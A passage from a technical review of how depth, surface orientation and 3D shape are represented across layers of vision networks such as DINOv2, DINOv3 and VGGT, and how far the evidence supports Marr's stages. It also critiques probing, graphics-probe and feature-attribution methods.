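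*CascadeJEPA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method at different points in the training of I-JEPA, a network that learns to predict the activations of hidden patches instead of their pixels. After 100 passes through the training images, a probe needed 16 directions to reach 98 per cent of its full depth score. After 600 passes it needed only 4, but the full score had fallen by 14.2 per cent, even though I-JEPA had become better at classifying images. The number of directions a probe needs is therefore a poor measure of the quality of a depth representation.

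It is also unclear whether the larger subspaces are properties of the network. Zhou, Zou and colleagues trained each probe three times from different random starting points. For DINOv2, the top 16 directions were nearly the same each time, with a similarity above 0.93 (1 means identical subspaces). The similarity was low for 64 or more directions, which is how many DINOv2 needs to reach its full score. There seems to be a stable core of depth directions, but the finer detail depends on directions that vary from probe to probe.

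### The order of the layers

The same weights roughly indicate which layers supply the depth information. Each direction in the joined vector has four blocks, one per layer, and Zhou and colleagues added up the squared weights in each block. In DINOv2, layers 12 and 18 had 36 and 37 per cent of the total, and layer 24 had only 10 per cent. The shares in iBOT and MAE were more even, between 19 and 33 per cent. These shares depend on the scale of the activations as well as their content. If one layer's activations were half as large, the probe would need weights twice as large to make the same prediction, and their squares would be four times as large.

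Zhou and colleagues trained linear probes on individual layers of DINOv2 to predict surface normals, depth and 40 object categories, all on NYUv2. The probes scored highest for normals at layer 18, for depth at layer 21 and for categories at layer 24, the last layer.

This partly agrees with Marr, who placed surfaces before objects. But he put depth and orientation in the same sketch and did not predict that orientation would come first. The last peak is also not evidence for his 3D model, because recognition may not require such a model.

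In the other two networks, MAE and iBOT, normals again peaked earliest, but the peaks for depth and categories were not sharply separated. In VGGT, which reconstructs scenes from several views, the gains for depth and normals appear in the same band of layers, according to *RegimeVGGT* (2026).

DINOv2's depth information also changes form across its layers. Up to layer 11, a probe limited to 8 directions did nearly as well as an unrestricted linear probe, but from about layer 12 it did worse. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as a shift in what the network represents. The middle layers could equally be adding finer depth detail, since the unrestricted probe's score was still rising towards its peak at layer 21.

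### A conflicting result from DINOv3

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination*, ran 100 NYUv2 photographs through the large version of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. This model also has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per patch. They used linear regression to predict depth from each layer and found that, unlike in DINOv2, R² rose all the way to the last layer. If the two results are comparable, the decline in DINOv2's final layers is peculiar to that model.

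Zhou and colleagues trained one probe for all their photographs, whereas Wang and colleagues fitted a separate regression to every photograph at every layer. A full-size NYUv2 photograph measures 640 by 480 pixels, and DINOv3 divides it into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which makes 40 × 30 = 1,200 patches. If Wang and colleagues used full-size photographs, each regression had 1,024 weights to fit 1,200 depth values.

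With so many weights, a regression can fit almost anything. If the predictors are random numbers, the expected R² is

R² = p / (n − 1)

where p is the number of predictors and n is the number of data points. Here it is 1,024/1,199, or about 0.85, with no depth information at all. Wang and colleagues do not give the image size for this analysis, but smaller images would make matters worse. An image of 512 by 384 pixels has only 768 patches, and a regression with 1,024 weights could normally match its depth map perfectly. A standard safeguard is to test the regression on patches that it was not fitted to, and Wang and colleagues describe no such test.

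Overfitting alone would not explain why R² rises, because every layer has the same number of predictors. But a separate regression for each photograph can also turn object categories into depths. If a photograph shows a chair at 2 metres, a table at 3 metres and a wall at 5 metres, the regression can assign the right distance to each even if the activations only distinguish the three objects. Object categories became steadily easier to read towards the end of DINOv2. If the same is true of DINOv3, these regressions would fit better towards the last layer even if depth itself became harder to read.

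Two other results from Wang and colleagues avoid the overfitting problem, but neither is conclusive. They averaged each photograph's activations and checked whether photographs with similar averages also had similar depth maps. The match improved in later layers, but this might be because later layers group photographs by type of room, and corridors, for example, tend to have similar depth maps.

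They also built a depth estimator on DINOv3 for KITTI, a dataset of street scenes. Replacing four evenly spaced layers with four copies of the last layer lowered the error from 1.794 to 1.743 metres. They trained DINOv3 together with the estimator for this experiment, so the result may not hold for the frozen network. Adding information from earlier layers then reduced the error to 1.721 metres.

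In a test more like that of Zhou and colleagues, Meta's *DINOv3* (2025) trained a linear probe on each layer of the largest DINOv3 model, which has 7 billion weights and 40 layers, using a standard training set for NYUv2. Scores for classification and for labelling regions rose smoothly from layer to layer, while depth was easiest to read around layer 32, though only slightly easier than at the last layer. This makes the regression method the more likely source of the conflict, although the two versions of DINOv3 differ greatly in size. A linear probe trained on many photographs and tested on new ones would settle the question for the smaller version.

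### What a peak shows

Even a well-measured peak shows only where a particular probe works best. *Perception Encoder* (2025) compares layers in nine vision networks, including the large DINOv2. With a spatial probe, DINOv2's depth score was best at layer 23, two layers later than Zhou and colleagues found with a linear probe. The RMSE was 0.297 metres at layer 23 and 0.308 metres at layer 24.

The order of the peaks also varied between networks. The best layer for depth came before the best layer for labelling regions in six of the nine, coincided with it in CLIP and one version of SigLIP2, and came after it in another version of SigLIP2. The depth probe was spatial and the labelling probe was linear, and this difference could itself shift the peaks relative to each other.

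Sanghavi's classifier has a similar problem. The average depth error was 0.875 metres at both layer 5 and layer 8, so to the precision reported, depth was as easy to read at layer 5 as at layer 8. Sanghavi nevertheless reported that object boundaries were easiest to read at layers 5 and 6 and depth at layer 8, and described the gap as a spatial hierarchy.

The points at which the two curves rise are better evidence than the peaks that boundaries become readable before depth. Between the input to the first layer and layer 3, the boundary score made about 96 per cent of its total improvement, while the depth error made only 20 per cent. The depth error then reached 95 per cent at layer 4, so the lead is only about one layer. The two scores also come from different sets of photographs, which weakens the comparison.

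Researchers who study language models faced the same difficulty earlier. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) reports that the layers of BERT, a language model, seem to follow the traditional steps of language analysis, from parts of speech to grammar to meaning. This order held on average, but not always for individual sentences.

*Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend, 2021) then showed that the order depended on the test examples. Examples that require the model to connect distant words tend to need later layers. Grammatical links between words came earlier than the recognition of names when the examples were of similar length, but later when the grammatical examples were long and the name examples were short. Changing the mix of lengths could put seven tasks in 196 different orders.

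Something similar could affect vision. The orientation of a textured floor may be clear from a small area, while its distance may depend on the layout of the whole room. Zhou and colleagues used the same photographs for all three properties, but one property may still require more of each photograph than another. Researchers could control for this by comparing only patches whose depth and orientation depend on similar amounts of the surrounding image.

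Further training can also move or remove a peak without changing the network's design. *From Recovery to Drop-off* compares a model trained on images and text with a version trained further to control a robot. In the original model, a probe of fixed size read depth more accurately from the last layers than from the layers just before them. After the robot training, accuracy dropped in the last layers instead, and in the final layer it fell from 75 to 51 per cent.

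Two overlapping curves that peak a few layers apart show that some information gradually becomes easier to read and then slightly harder. This could happen in a network that works on surfaces and objects at the same time, so it doesn't establish that the network has distinct stages. When the depth curve falls, depth may still be present alongside the information that later layers have added.

A sharp change in how the network processes an image would be stronger evidence of distinct stages. *Perception Encoder* describes one in its own 50-layer network. Up to layer 32, patches attend mainly to their surroundings. At layer 33, all the other patches start drawing information from a few background patches. The network's activations were best for tracking objects through a video at layer 32. Depth kept getting easier to read from the activations until layer 39, and region labels until layer 44.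 The network therefore has at least one clear boundary between phases of processing, but that boundary does not separate depth from object categories.

### Whether depth and orientation have separate directions

Depth and surface orientation could peak at different layers and still share the same directions, or peak together and occupy different ones. Researchers can measure the overlap between two subspaces with principal angles. If the columns of A are perpendicular unit vectors spanning one subspace, and those of B do the same for the other, the smallest angle θ between the subspaces satisfies

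cos θ = σ_max(AᵀB)

where σ_max is the largest singular value. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026) uses this formula to compare the directions for number with those for a second visual quantity. An angle of 0 degrees means that the subspaces share at least one direction, and 90 degrees means that they share none and are fully perpendicular. In the three-activation example, average distance used (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the slant used (0, 0, 1), which are 90 degrees apart. If the slant had used (0.8, 0, 0.6) instead, the angle would have been about 61 degrees.

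Good probe scores for two properties do not show how large the angle between their subspaces is. *Face, Whole-Person, and Object Classification in a Unified Space* (2025) describes networks in which a linear classifier can separate faces, whole people and objects, although even the largest angles between their subspaces were close to zero. Faces and objects can sit at opposite ends of the same direction, so a classifier can separate them easily without each having its own direction.

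No published study appears to have measured these angles for depth and surface normals. The weak correlation between DINOv2's depth errors and normal errors is at most a hint that the two are separate. Zhou and colleagues trained linear probes for both properties on the same layers of DINOv2, so they could calculate the angles from the probes' existing weights.

Two random 16-dimensional subspaces of a 1,024-dimensional space are normally more than 70 degrees apart, so a large angle between the depth and orientation subspaces alone would be weak evidence that the network separates the two. A small angle could result from the photographs used, because indoor floors face upwards and are often close to the camera, and a depth probe may learn to use orientation as a clue. Researchers could avoid this by rendering walls and varying their distance and slant independently.

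## Direct tests of the sequence from 2D to 2.5D to 3D

In *Revisiting Marr in Face*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested Marr's three-stage sequence more directly than by finding the layers where depth and surface normals are easiest to read. They had networks redraw a face from three levels of processing, then checked whether each drawing used a flat surface, a shallow relief or a full 3D shape. The drawings went from flat to shallow relief to full 3D, and Zhu and colleagues concluded that deep networks follow Marr's sequence. But their networks had an unusual training objective, which may account for much of the result.

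### How the graphics probe works

The main network was a 12-layer transformer that divides a photograph into windows. Its first layers use 64 windows, and a token can draw information only from its own window. The network then merges neighbouring windows into 16, then four, then one that covers the whole picture. Zhu and colleagues added an extra token to each window to collect information from the other tokens through attention, and studied these extra tokens at a low level (16 windows), a middle level (four) and a high level (one).

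A graphics probe turns an extra token into a depth map, a map of surface colour without shading, a camera view and a description of the lighting. A renderer, which is a program that draws pictures from such descriptions, then tries to reproduce the photograph:

Î = Λ(D, A, V, L)

Here Î is the redrawn image, Λ is the renderer, and D, A, V and L are the depth, surface colour, view and lighting. The low level has 16 graphics probes, the middle level has four and the high level has six. At each pixel the renderer uses only the probe with the highest depth value, but it averages the views and lighting across all the probes.

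A photograph can be redrawn in more than one way, for example as a flat surface painted with the photograph's own colours or as a 3D head with plain skin, lit from one side. Zhu and colleagues took the version the probe produced as a sign of what the network represents at that level.

The study used about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, most facing the camera, and about 19,000 images rendered from scans of 41 heads. The scanned heads appeared at 13 angles, from one profile to the other.

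### Flat, shallow and full faces

For each image, Zhu and colleagues measured how much the depth varied across the map and how much the normals varied in the direction of the camera. These are the averages, in thousandths:

| Network | Low: depth | Low: normals | Middle: depth | Middle: normals | High: depth | High: normals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main network | 0.209 | 1.16 | 1.99 | 52.4 | 16.3 | 41.8 |
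| Vision transformer | 0.178 | 1.67 | 0.759 | 35.3 | 18.7 | 43.3 |
| Swin transformer | 0.188 | 1.92 | 1.93 | 31.0 | 18.1 | 64.4 |
| ResNet18 (convolutional) | 0.262 | 2.93 | 1.12 | 26.4 | 18.4 | 63.7 |
| VGG16 (convolutional) | 0.210 | 2.71 | 2.59 | 29.8 | 15.4 | 59.6 |

At the low level, the main network drew the face on a nearly flat surface. At the middle level, the eyes, nose and mouth had visible edges, but from the side the face was almost as flat as the portrait on a coin. Only the high level produced a face with full depth. The other four networks showed the same pattern.

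A shallow surface can have widely varying normals because normals depend on slope, not height. A ridge 1 millimetre high and 2 millimetres wide has the same slopes as one 10 centimetres high and 20 centimetres wide. In the main network, normal variation grew about 45-fold from the low level to the middle and then fell slightly, while depth variation grew about tenfold at the first step and eightfold at the second.

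The camera view also changed between levels. At the low and middle levels, the camera always faced the depth map squarely, so a turned head appeared turned in the map. At the high level, the map showed a face looking straight ahead and the camera moved around it, mostly up to 50 degrees to either side. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a shift from viewer-centred to object-centred coordinates. In line with this, some middle-level probes were active mainly for left-facing heads and others for right-facing ones, whereas each high-level probe produced a part of the face, such as the forehead or jaw, from any angle.

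### Whether the training produced the sequence

Zhu and colleagues trained each network together with its graphics probes, rather than probing finished recognition networks. The training used unlabelled pictures and aimed to make the redrawn image match the original. The extra tokens also took part in the network's attention steps. Each level therefore learned to supply what a 3D renderer needs. The result applies to networks built to redraw faces this way and does not show that a face recogniser or DINOv2 passes through the same stages.

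The loss also favoured an object-centred description by comparing the photograph with a second image, drawn from mirrored depth and colour maps. If the maps show a head turned to the left, the mirrored maps show it turned to the right, and the second image matches the photograph badly. Mirroring changes little if the maps show a face looking straight ahead, and the camera view can then account for the turn of the head in the photograph.

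Training presumably put the same pressure on the lower levels, but they were less able to adapt to it. Their views came from 16 or four separate tokens, each covering only part of the face in the main network, and the renderer averaged them. To adapt, the tokens would have had to encode the same head angle. At the high level, all six probes came from one token that covered the whole face.

The camera view also affects how much depth matters. Suppose a point on a head is at horizontal position x and at distance z in front of the head's axis. If the head turns by an angle θ, then under parallel projection the point appears at

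x′ = x cos θ + z sin θ

With θ = 0, this equals x, so depth has no effect on where the point appears and can only change the shading. With θ = 30 degrees, the tip of a nose 10 centimetres in front of the axis moves 5 centimetres sideways. The low and middle levels pointed the camera straight at the map, so their depth maps could affect little besides shading, and small, steep ridges are enough to change the shading. The shallow relief and the viewer-centred view at the middle level may therefore have the same cause.

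The growing windows could also have contributed. A low-level token in the main network covers one sixteenth of the picture, perhaps a piece of cheek, which is too little to reveal the shape of a head. But the ordinary vision transformer showed the same pattern without these windows, and in the two convolutional networks, each probe received an average over the whole picture. The windows are therefore unlikely to be the only cause. A simpler explanation still applies to all five networks. Working out the shape of a whole head takes several layers, so an early layer would do it poorly whether or not the network has distinct stages.

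The number of probes does not explain the trend in depth by itself, since it falls from 16 to four and then rises to six. The cut-off for calling a shape 3D is a depth variation of 15 thousandths, which VGG16 only just passes, at 15.4. Any cut-off between 2.6 and 15.4 would sort the levels in the same way, because no middle level exceeds 2.59.

A further experiment is the best evidence that the design alone did not produce the result. When Zhu and colleagues trained a network only on frontal faces, the depth at the high level stayed below the cut-off. Training only on profile faces at a single angle also failed to produce a full 3D shape, so the architecture and probes do not guarantee one. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a network needs to see objects from varied viewpoints to form a 3D representation. The equation above suggests that this holds for their networks because accurate depth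 does little to improve the drawing when every face has the same view.

Depth at the high level rose suddenly around the 15th pass through the training images, and the normals there stayed fairly uniform until variation at the middle level was close to its peak. This order could mean that the high level depends on the middle one, as Marr's theory requires, or just that the high level is slower to learn. Zhu and colleagues did not disrupt the middle level to see whether the high level would still form.

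The labels "2.5D" and "3D" fit Marr's stages only loosely. A real nose is several centimetres in front of the ears, so an almost flat face lacks the rough depth that his 2.5D sketch includes. The probe also derives surface normals from its depth map and has no separate output for them, so the experiment cannot show that the middle level stores orientation.

At the high level, the output is still a depth map with one distance per pixel, so it cannot include the back of the head. It also contains none of the axes and volumes of Marr's 3D model. It is closer to a 2.5D sketch moved into face-centred coordinates.

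### A middle stage in networks and monkeys

Yildirim, Belledonne and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient inverse graphics in biological face processing*, also used a graphics program, but they did not attach one to the middle of their network. Their program starts with a face's 3D shape and texture, the head's angle and the lighting. From these it computes maps of surface normals and surface colour, then draws the image. The network learned to recover the starting values from the image. Its training included no targets for the normals or the colour map, so any resemblance to them in the middle layers would have developed without training to produce it.

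Yildirim and colleagues compared the network with earlier recordings from three successive levels of the face-processing system in macaque monkeys. The monkeys had viewed 175 photographs of 25 people in seven poses. Neurons at the first level responded mainly to the head's pose. Those at the second level responded similarly to mirror-image poses, and those at the third responded to the person's identity across poses.

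Network activations and neural responses have no common units, so the researchers compared patterns of similarity. For each brain level and each network layer, they calculated the similarity between the responses to every pair of photographs. They then summarised each pattern by how strongly it reflected particular views, mirror symmetry and identity. Across the three levels, the network's summaries had a correlation of 0.96 with the monkeys', compared with only 0.36 for a version of VGG, a convolutional network trained to recognise faces. Each correlation was calculated from only nine pairs of numbers.

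To interpret the first brain level, Yildirim and colleagues calculated the same kind of similarity pattern directly from the surface normals and colours of the photographed faces. Both patterns matched the first brain level better than did those from the raw pixels or from the image of the face with its background removed. These 2.5D quantities also explained the network's middle layer better than raw pixels did. This is some evidence that both the monkeys and the network have a middle stage like Marr's.

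However, turning a head changes nearly all of its surface normals. Different people's faces have similar normal maps when they are in the same pose, and the first brain level responds mainly to pose. A system that represented only the angle of the head might therefore match that level about as well. None of the candidates that Yildirim and colleagues compared isolates this angle.

Yildirim and colleagues found that the training target mattered. A network of the same design, trained to rebuild images through another neural network instead of a graphics program, did not reproduce the full sequence of brain responses. The face recogniser's last two layers were almost the same, with nothing like the change between the second and third brain levels. They suggest that the recogniser goes from image features to identity without representing the 3D face. If so, the sequence in Zhu's networks may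 also depend on training with 3D graphics.

In *Multiarea processing in body patches of the primate inferotemporal cortex*, Yilmaz, Shah and colleagues (2025) extended the approach from faces to bodies by training a network to recover 3D human and monkey bodies from images. According to Neuroscience News' *Inverse Graphics*, the network's stages matched activity in two areas of the macaque brain that process body shape.

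### 3D effects missing from recognition networks

Networks trained only to recognise objects are a better test of whether Marr's stages arise without 3D training. Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, tested such networks for effects known from human perception. In one of these effects, people quickly spot a drawing of a cuboid whose Y-shaped junction of lines differs from that of the cuboids around it, because it seems to have a different 3D orientation. They find the same change in the lines much harder to spot in a flat pattern.

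Jacob and colleagues turned this into a measurement of distances between activation vectors:

index = (d₁ − d₂) / (d₁ + d₂)

where d₁ is the distance between the two cuboids and d₂ is the distance between two flat patterns with the same difference in their lines. If d₁ is 3 and d₂ is 2, the index is 0.2, and the positive value means that the cuboids are farther apart, as they are for people. In VGG16, the index was close to zero or negative in every layer. Four other trained networks, including the 152-layer ResNet-152, also lacked the effect.

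The networks also failed two tests of overlapping shapes. People treat a square partly hidden behind a disc as similar to the same two shapes side by side, since they see the square as continuing behind the disc. They also find it hard to notice which shape is in front. VGG16 represented flat patterns with matching differences as more similar than the overlapping shapes, which is the reverse of human perception. The mismatch shrank in later layers of VGG16 but not in those of a network with random weights, so training had moved VGG16 towards the human result without reaching it.

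VGG16 was also one of the networks that produced faces with full depth in Zhu and colleagues' study. Its design therefore doesn't prevent it from producing such shapes, so the difference in results must come from the training or the test. Jacob and colleagues tested it with simple drawings unlike the photographs in the training set, though they point out that people respond sensibly to such drawings without practice.

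Their measure could also miss a 3D representation because it compares whole activation vectors. If these networks encode depth in a small subspace, as DINOv2 seems to, a change in depth might barely affect the total distance. The result shows that 3D shape does not affect overall similarity in these networks as it does in people, but the networks could still have information about it.

### Shading and unusual viewpoints

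If a network used shading to work out surface orientation, as Marr proposed for human vision, shading should help most when an object's outline reveals little about its shape. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (Cutler, Baumel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 computer models of objects such as elephants and mugs. Each object was covered with the texture of another, so an elephant might have the pattern of a butterfly's wings. One set of images included shading and shadows, and the other had only the outline filled with texture.

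When objects faced the viewer or appeared in profile, people identified 95 per cent of them by shape, with or without shading. When objects faced away, shading raised their accuracy from 85 to 94 per cent. Shading helped the five recognition networks more with the usual views, where accuracy rose by an average of 12 percentage points, than with the unusual ones, where it rose by 8. Cutler and colleagues conclude that people use shading to work out 3D shape, whereas the networks treat it as another kind of surface pattern.

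There is some doubt about this contrast because people already scored 95 per cent on the usual views, so shading could hardly have helped them there, while the networks had plenty of room to improve. But a ceiling effect cannot explain why the networks gained less from shading on the unusual views.

Cutler and colleagues then retrained only the last layer of a vision transformer to classify the objects by shape, using shaded images from the usual viewpoints. With shading, its accuracy was 98 per cent on usual views and 92 per cent on unusual views. Without shading, it was 86 and 78 per cent. The drop was smaller with shading, as it was for people, so the network's activations already contained information about shape that its original classifier had not used. But the test used the same 100 objects as the retraining, so the classifier may have learned features of those particular objects.

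### Matching objects across viewpoints

A more demanding test is to recognise an unfamiliar object from a new angle. O'Connell, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human-Level 3D Visual Inferences With Deep Neural Networks*, showed people an object and asked which of two other pictures showed the same object from a different viewpoint. The wrong answer was always another object of the same category, so recognising the category did not help. People chose correctly 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers counted a network as choosing the picture whose activations were more similar to those for the first picture. Standard convolutional networks averaged 70 per cent, vision transformers 71 per cent and DINOv2 models 73 per cent.

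O'Connell and colleagues also trained networks on more than 30,000 computer models of objects. Some learned to link two views of the same object, for instance by drawing it from a new angle. The best of these scored 93 per cent. Versions trained on one view at a time scored below 60 per cent, lower than the standard networks.

This complicates the lesson from Zhu's frontal faces. The single-view networks also received images of objects from many angles, but that variety was not enough for them to match shapes across views. Zhu's networks received one image at a time too, but their renderer may have made the difference. It could only draw a face as a lit surface seen from some angle, which favored using the same 3D face for different views.

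The advantage of linking views was also limited to familiar kinds of object. When O'Connell and colleagues left cars, planes or chairs out of training, the networks did much worse on the missing category. On abstract shapes, the best network scored 64 per cent and people averaged 65 per cent, but the network's pattern of correct answers was no closer to the human pattern than random answers with the same accuracy would be.

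Training on real scenes gave better results. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) tested the reconstruction network VGGT in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*. VGGT passes DINOv2's activations through 24 further layers that learned to predict depth and camera position from several photographs of a scene. The task was to pick the odd one out from two views of one object and one view of another. The objects included abstract shapes, and VGGT had no training on the task. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect), VGGT scored 83.0, people 78.9 and DINOv2 28.5. The difference between VGGT and people was not statistically significant.

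The comparison with DINOv2 is not entirely even. Bonnen and colleagues used VGGT's confidence estimates for its depth predictions to pick the odd object out. For DINOv2 they compared whole activation vectors, which could again hide information held in a small subspace. VGGT was also trained on measured depth, so its success does not show that depth stages emerge without depth supervision.

Bonnen and colleagues then compared VGGT's layers with human reaction times. For each test, they found the first layer where the correct answer could be read and remained readable in all later layers. People took about 31 milliseconds longer for every additional layer that VGGT needed. The correlation was 0.80 when the researchers grouped the tests by layer, but 0.16 when they controlled for VGGT's confidence. They acknowledge that the link may reflect how hard each test is rather than a shared method.

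VGGT also may not have needed Marr's final stage. In selected examples from its 15th layer, attention from a point on an object in one photograph went to the same point on the object in the other. A network could tell that two pictures show the same chair by matching enough points this way, without describing the chair by its own axes. Human-level accuracy on this test is therefore not evidence of an object-centred 3D model.

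### Surfaces that the viewer cannot see

Hidden surfaces offer another way to look beyond the 2.5D sketch. If a closed box stands in front of a wall, a line of sight through the box might meet its front at 1 metre, its back at 1.3 metres and the wall at 3 metres. A depth map, like the 2.5D sketch, records only the first distance, while a layered depth image records all three.

*Zero-Shot Novel Depth Synthesis Using 3D Foundation Models Scene Representations* (Akola and Fouhey, 2026) tested whether the depths of hidden surfaces can be read from VGGT and from WorldMirror, a similar network. Both networks have a component that turns their activations into a depth map. Akola and Fouhey changed the last layer of this component to produce four depths per pixel and trained only that layer. The new layer could do little computation, so most of the information about hidden surfaces had to be in the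 activations already.

They measured the average error as a fraction of the true distance. A baseline that always predicted the dataset's average layered image had an error of 0.319. The error was 0.197 with VGGT (38 per cent lower) and 0.167 with WorldMirror (48 per cent lower). Their example images also show plausible surfaces behind the visible ones.

These scores combine all four layers, however, and the first layer is the visible surface, which both networks had already learned to predict. Assuming the average image is equally inaccurate for every layer, perfect predictions for visible surfaces alone would explain VGGT's result if those surfaces made up 38 per cent of the scored points, and WorldMirror's if they made up 48 per cent. The networks' predictions for hidden surfaces could then be no better than the average image. If all four layers were equally common, visible surfaces would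 make up only 25 per cent of the points, and both networks must then have predicted some hidden surfaces too. But many lines of sight may meet fewer than four surfaces, which would raise the share of visible ones.

If separate scores for the hidden layers confirm the finding, the activations of these networks contain more than a 2.5D sketch, but they still do not match Marr's 3D model, because a layered depth image records every distance from the camera. Marr's theory has no stage that describes hidden surfaces from the viewer's position.

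## Feature attribution and learned dictionaries of visual features

Feature attribution scores how much each part of the input, or each internal feature, contributed to a network's output. A probe can find only a property that researchers chose in advance, such as depth, but attribution could in principle reveal a stage that nobody had thought to look for. Scores for internal features come closer to this than scores for pixels, which cannot reveal such a stage.

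### Scoring the pixels

The simplest score is the gradient, ∂F/∂xᵢ, which measures how much the output F changes when pixel xᵢ changes slightly. It can miss inputs that matter. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input, F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the only reason the output is 1 rather than 0.

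Their own method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the actual image x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second half. The average is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The scores for all pixels always add up to the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline. Occlusion, a more direct method, covers one region of the image at a time and records how much the output changes.

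Sundararajan and colleagues also required that two networks with the same output for every input receive the same scores, however they are built. This suits a method that explains outputs, but it prevents the method from detecting stages. Suppose that in some artificial set of images, depth in metres is always twice the brightness. One network doubles the brightness at two points to get their depths, then subtracts the first depth from the second to get the slope. Another subtracts the brightness values first, then doubles the difference. If the brightness values are 2 and 2.375, both networks give a slope of 0.75, and integrated gradients with a black baseline gives each network the scores −4 and 4.75. Apart from the minus sign, these scores equal the depths at the two points, but only the first network computes those depths.

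Gradients and occlusion have the same limitation. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time, depends on how the network is built, but it still only scores each pixel and does not describe what any layer represents. A better-justified formula would not change this. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that several different sets of requirements lead to integrated gradients, and all of them concern how to divide an output among the inputs.

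Attribution is further complicated in depth networks because they produce a separate output for every pixel, so a full set of attribution maps for one 640 by 480 image would contain 307,200 maps. *Towards Interpretable Deep Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2021) concludes that the usual methods cannot be applied directly. Hu, Zhang and Okatani (2019) had reached the same conclusion in *Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation*. They trained a second network to hide as much of each image as possible while keeping the depth map nearly the same. On NYUv2, the RMSE of one depth network was 0.555 metres with the whole image and 0.758 metres with about 36 per cent of the pixels.

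The remaining pixels included some edges but not others. In one room, the mask dropped a strong edge at the bottom of a cabinet and kept a weaker one where the cabinet met the wall. In street scenes, it kept a guard rail and the area around the vanishing point, but not the white line on the road. When Hu and colleagues used the output of an edge detector as the mask, the depth estimates were worse. The depth networks therefore seem to depend on edges that reveal the layout of the scene. The masks are evidence of which parts of a street matter, but they don't show whether any layer represents the orientation of the road.

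### Maps that follow the picture

Attribution maps often look convincing because they outline the object the network recognised. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones in steps, from the output back to the input, and made new maps after each step. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, gave almost the same maps even when every weight was random. Plain gradient maps changed, as maps that depend on learned weights should.

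With integrated gradients, the shape of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were given random weights, but the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer matched the original. The method multiplies each averaged gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so part of the bird's outline comes directly from the photograph, which helps explain why the shape remained visible.

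Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, replied that a method can fail this test for other reasons. If the early layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the lake should score low both before and after the later layers are randomized. Noisy maps also do better on the test, because two noisy maps rarely resemble each other. When they covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation did better than the plain gradient. But their argument about early layers does not apply once every weight is random, so it cannot fully explain why guided backpropagation fails the test.

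To test what the maps respond to, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs. For some networks, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dog images and 20 per cent of the cat images, which made it a useful clue. For others it appeared on half of the images of each animal, and for a third group it never appeared in training. The first group relied on the watermark. When it no longer indicated the animal, their score for separating cats from dogs fell from 0.92 to 0.79, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

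The attribution maps barely reflected this difference. In all three groups, pixels in the watermarked area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. Depending on the attribution method, the watermark's presence explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in importance. Whether the watermark had been a useful clue in training or evenly split between the classes explained only 2 to 3 per cent. The networks that had never encountered a watermark in training gave it the most importance.

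Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly follow whatever stands out in the picture. When they reversed the colour code, so that bright pixels had low numbers, several methods gave the watermark less importance than usual. However, they also discarded the sign of every score, and in the earlier randomisation test it was the signs that changed with the weights. Signed maps might therefore reveal more about a network than these percentages suggest.

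When looking for Marr's stages, the main danger is mistaking edges in an attribution map for evidence that the network represents edges, as in a primal sketch. Clark and colleagues got similar maps from a simple edge filter that involves no trained network.

### A dictionary for DINOv2

The same calculations work on internal features, provided that researchers have a list of features to score. Individual units are an obvious choice, but Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, argue that a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. They built their list with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation vector a as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

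a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_c d_c

Each entry d is a vector of the same length as a, and z is how strongly the entry is active. For any one token, nearly all the strengths are zero. Fel and colleagues fitted a dictionary of 32,000 entries to the output tokens of the base-size DINOv2, with 8 entries active per token. The dictionary has about 40 times as many entries as each token has dimensions (768). The reconstructions captured more than 88 per cent of the variation in the activations, but the part they missed could contain some depth information.

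To find out which entries matter for depth, they used a linear probe. If the probe predicts depth as w · a, then substituting the dictionary for a gives a sum in which entry j contributes zⱼ(w · dⱼ). Its importance is the average contribution:

importanceⱼ = mean(zⱼ) × (w · dⱼ)

The second factor is the entry's alignment with the readout. Suppose that tokens have two activations, the readout is w = (4, 3), and the dictionary has three entries:

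| Feature | Entry | Mean activation | Alignment | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converging lines | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Shadow | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Fur | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

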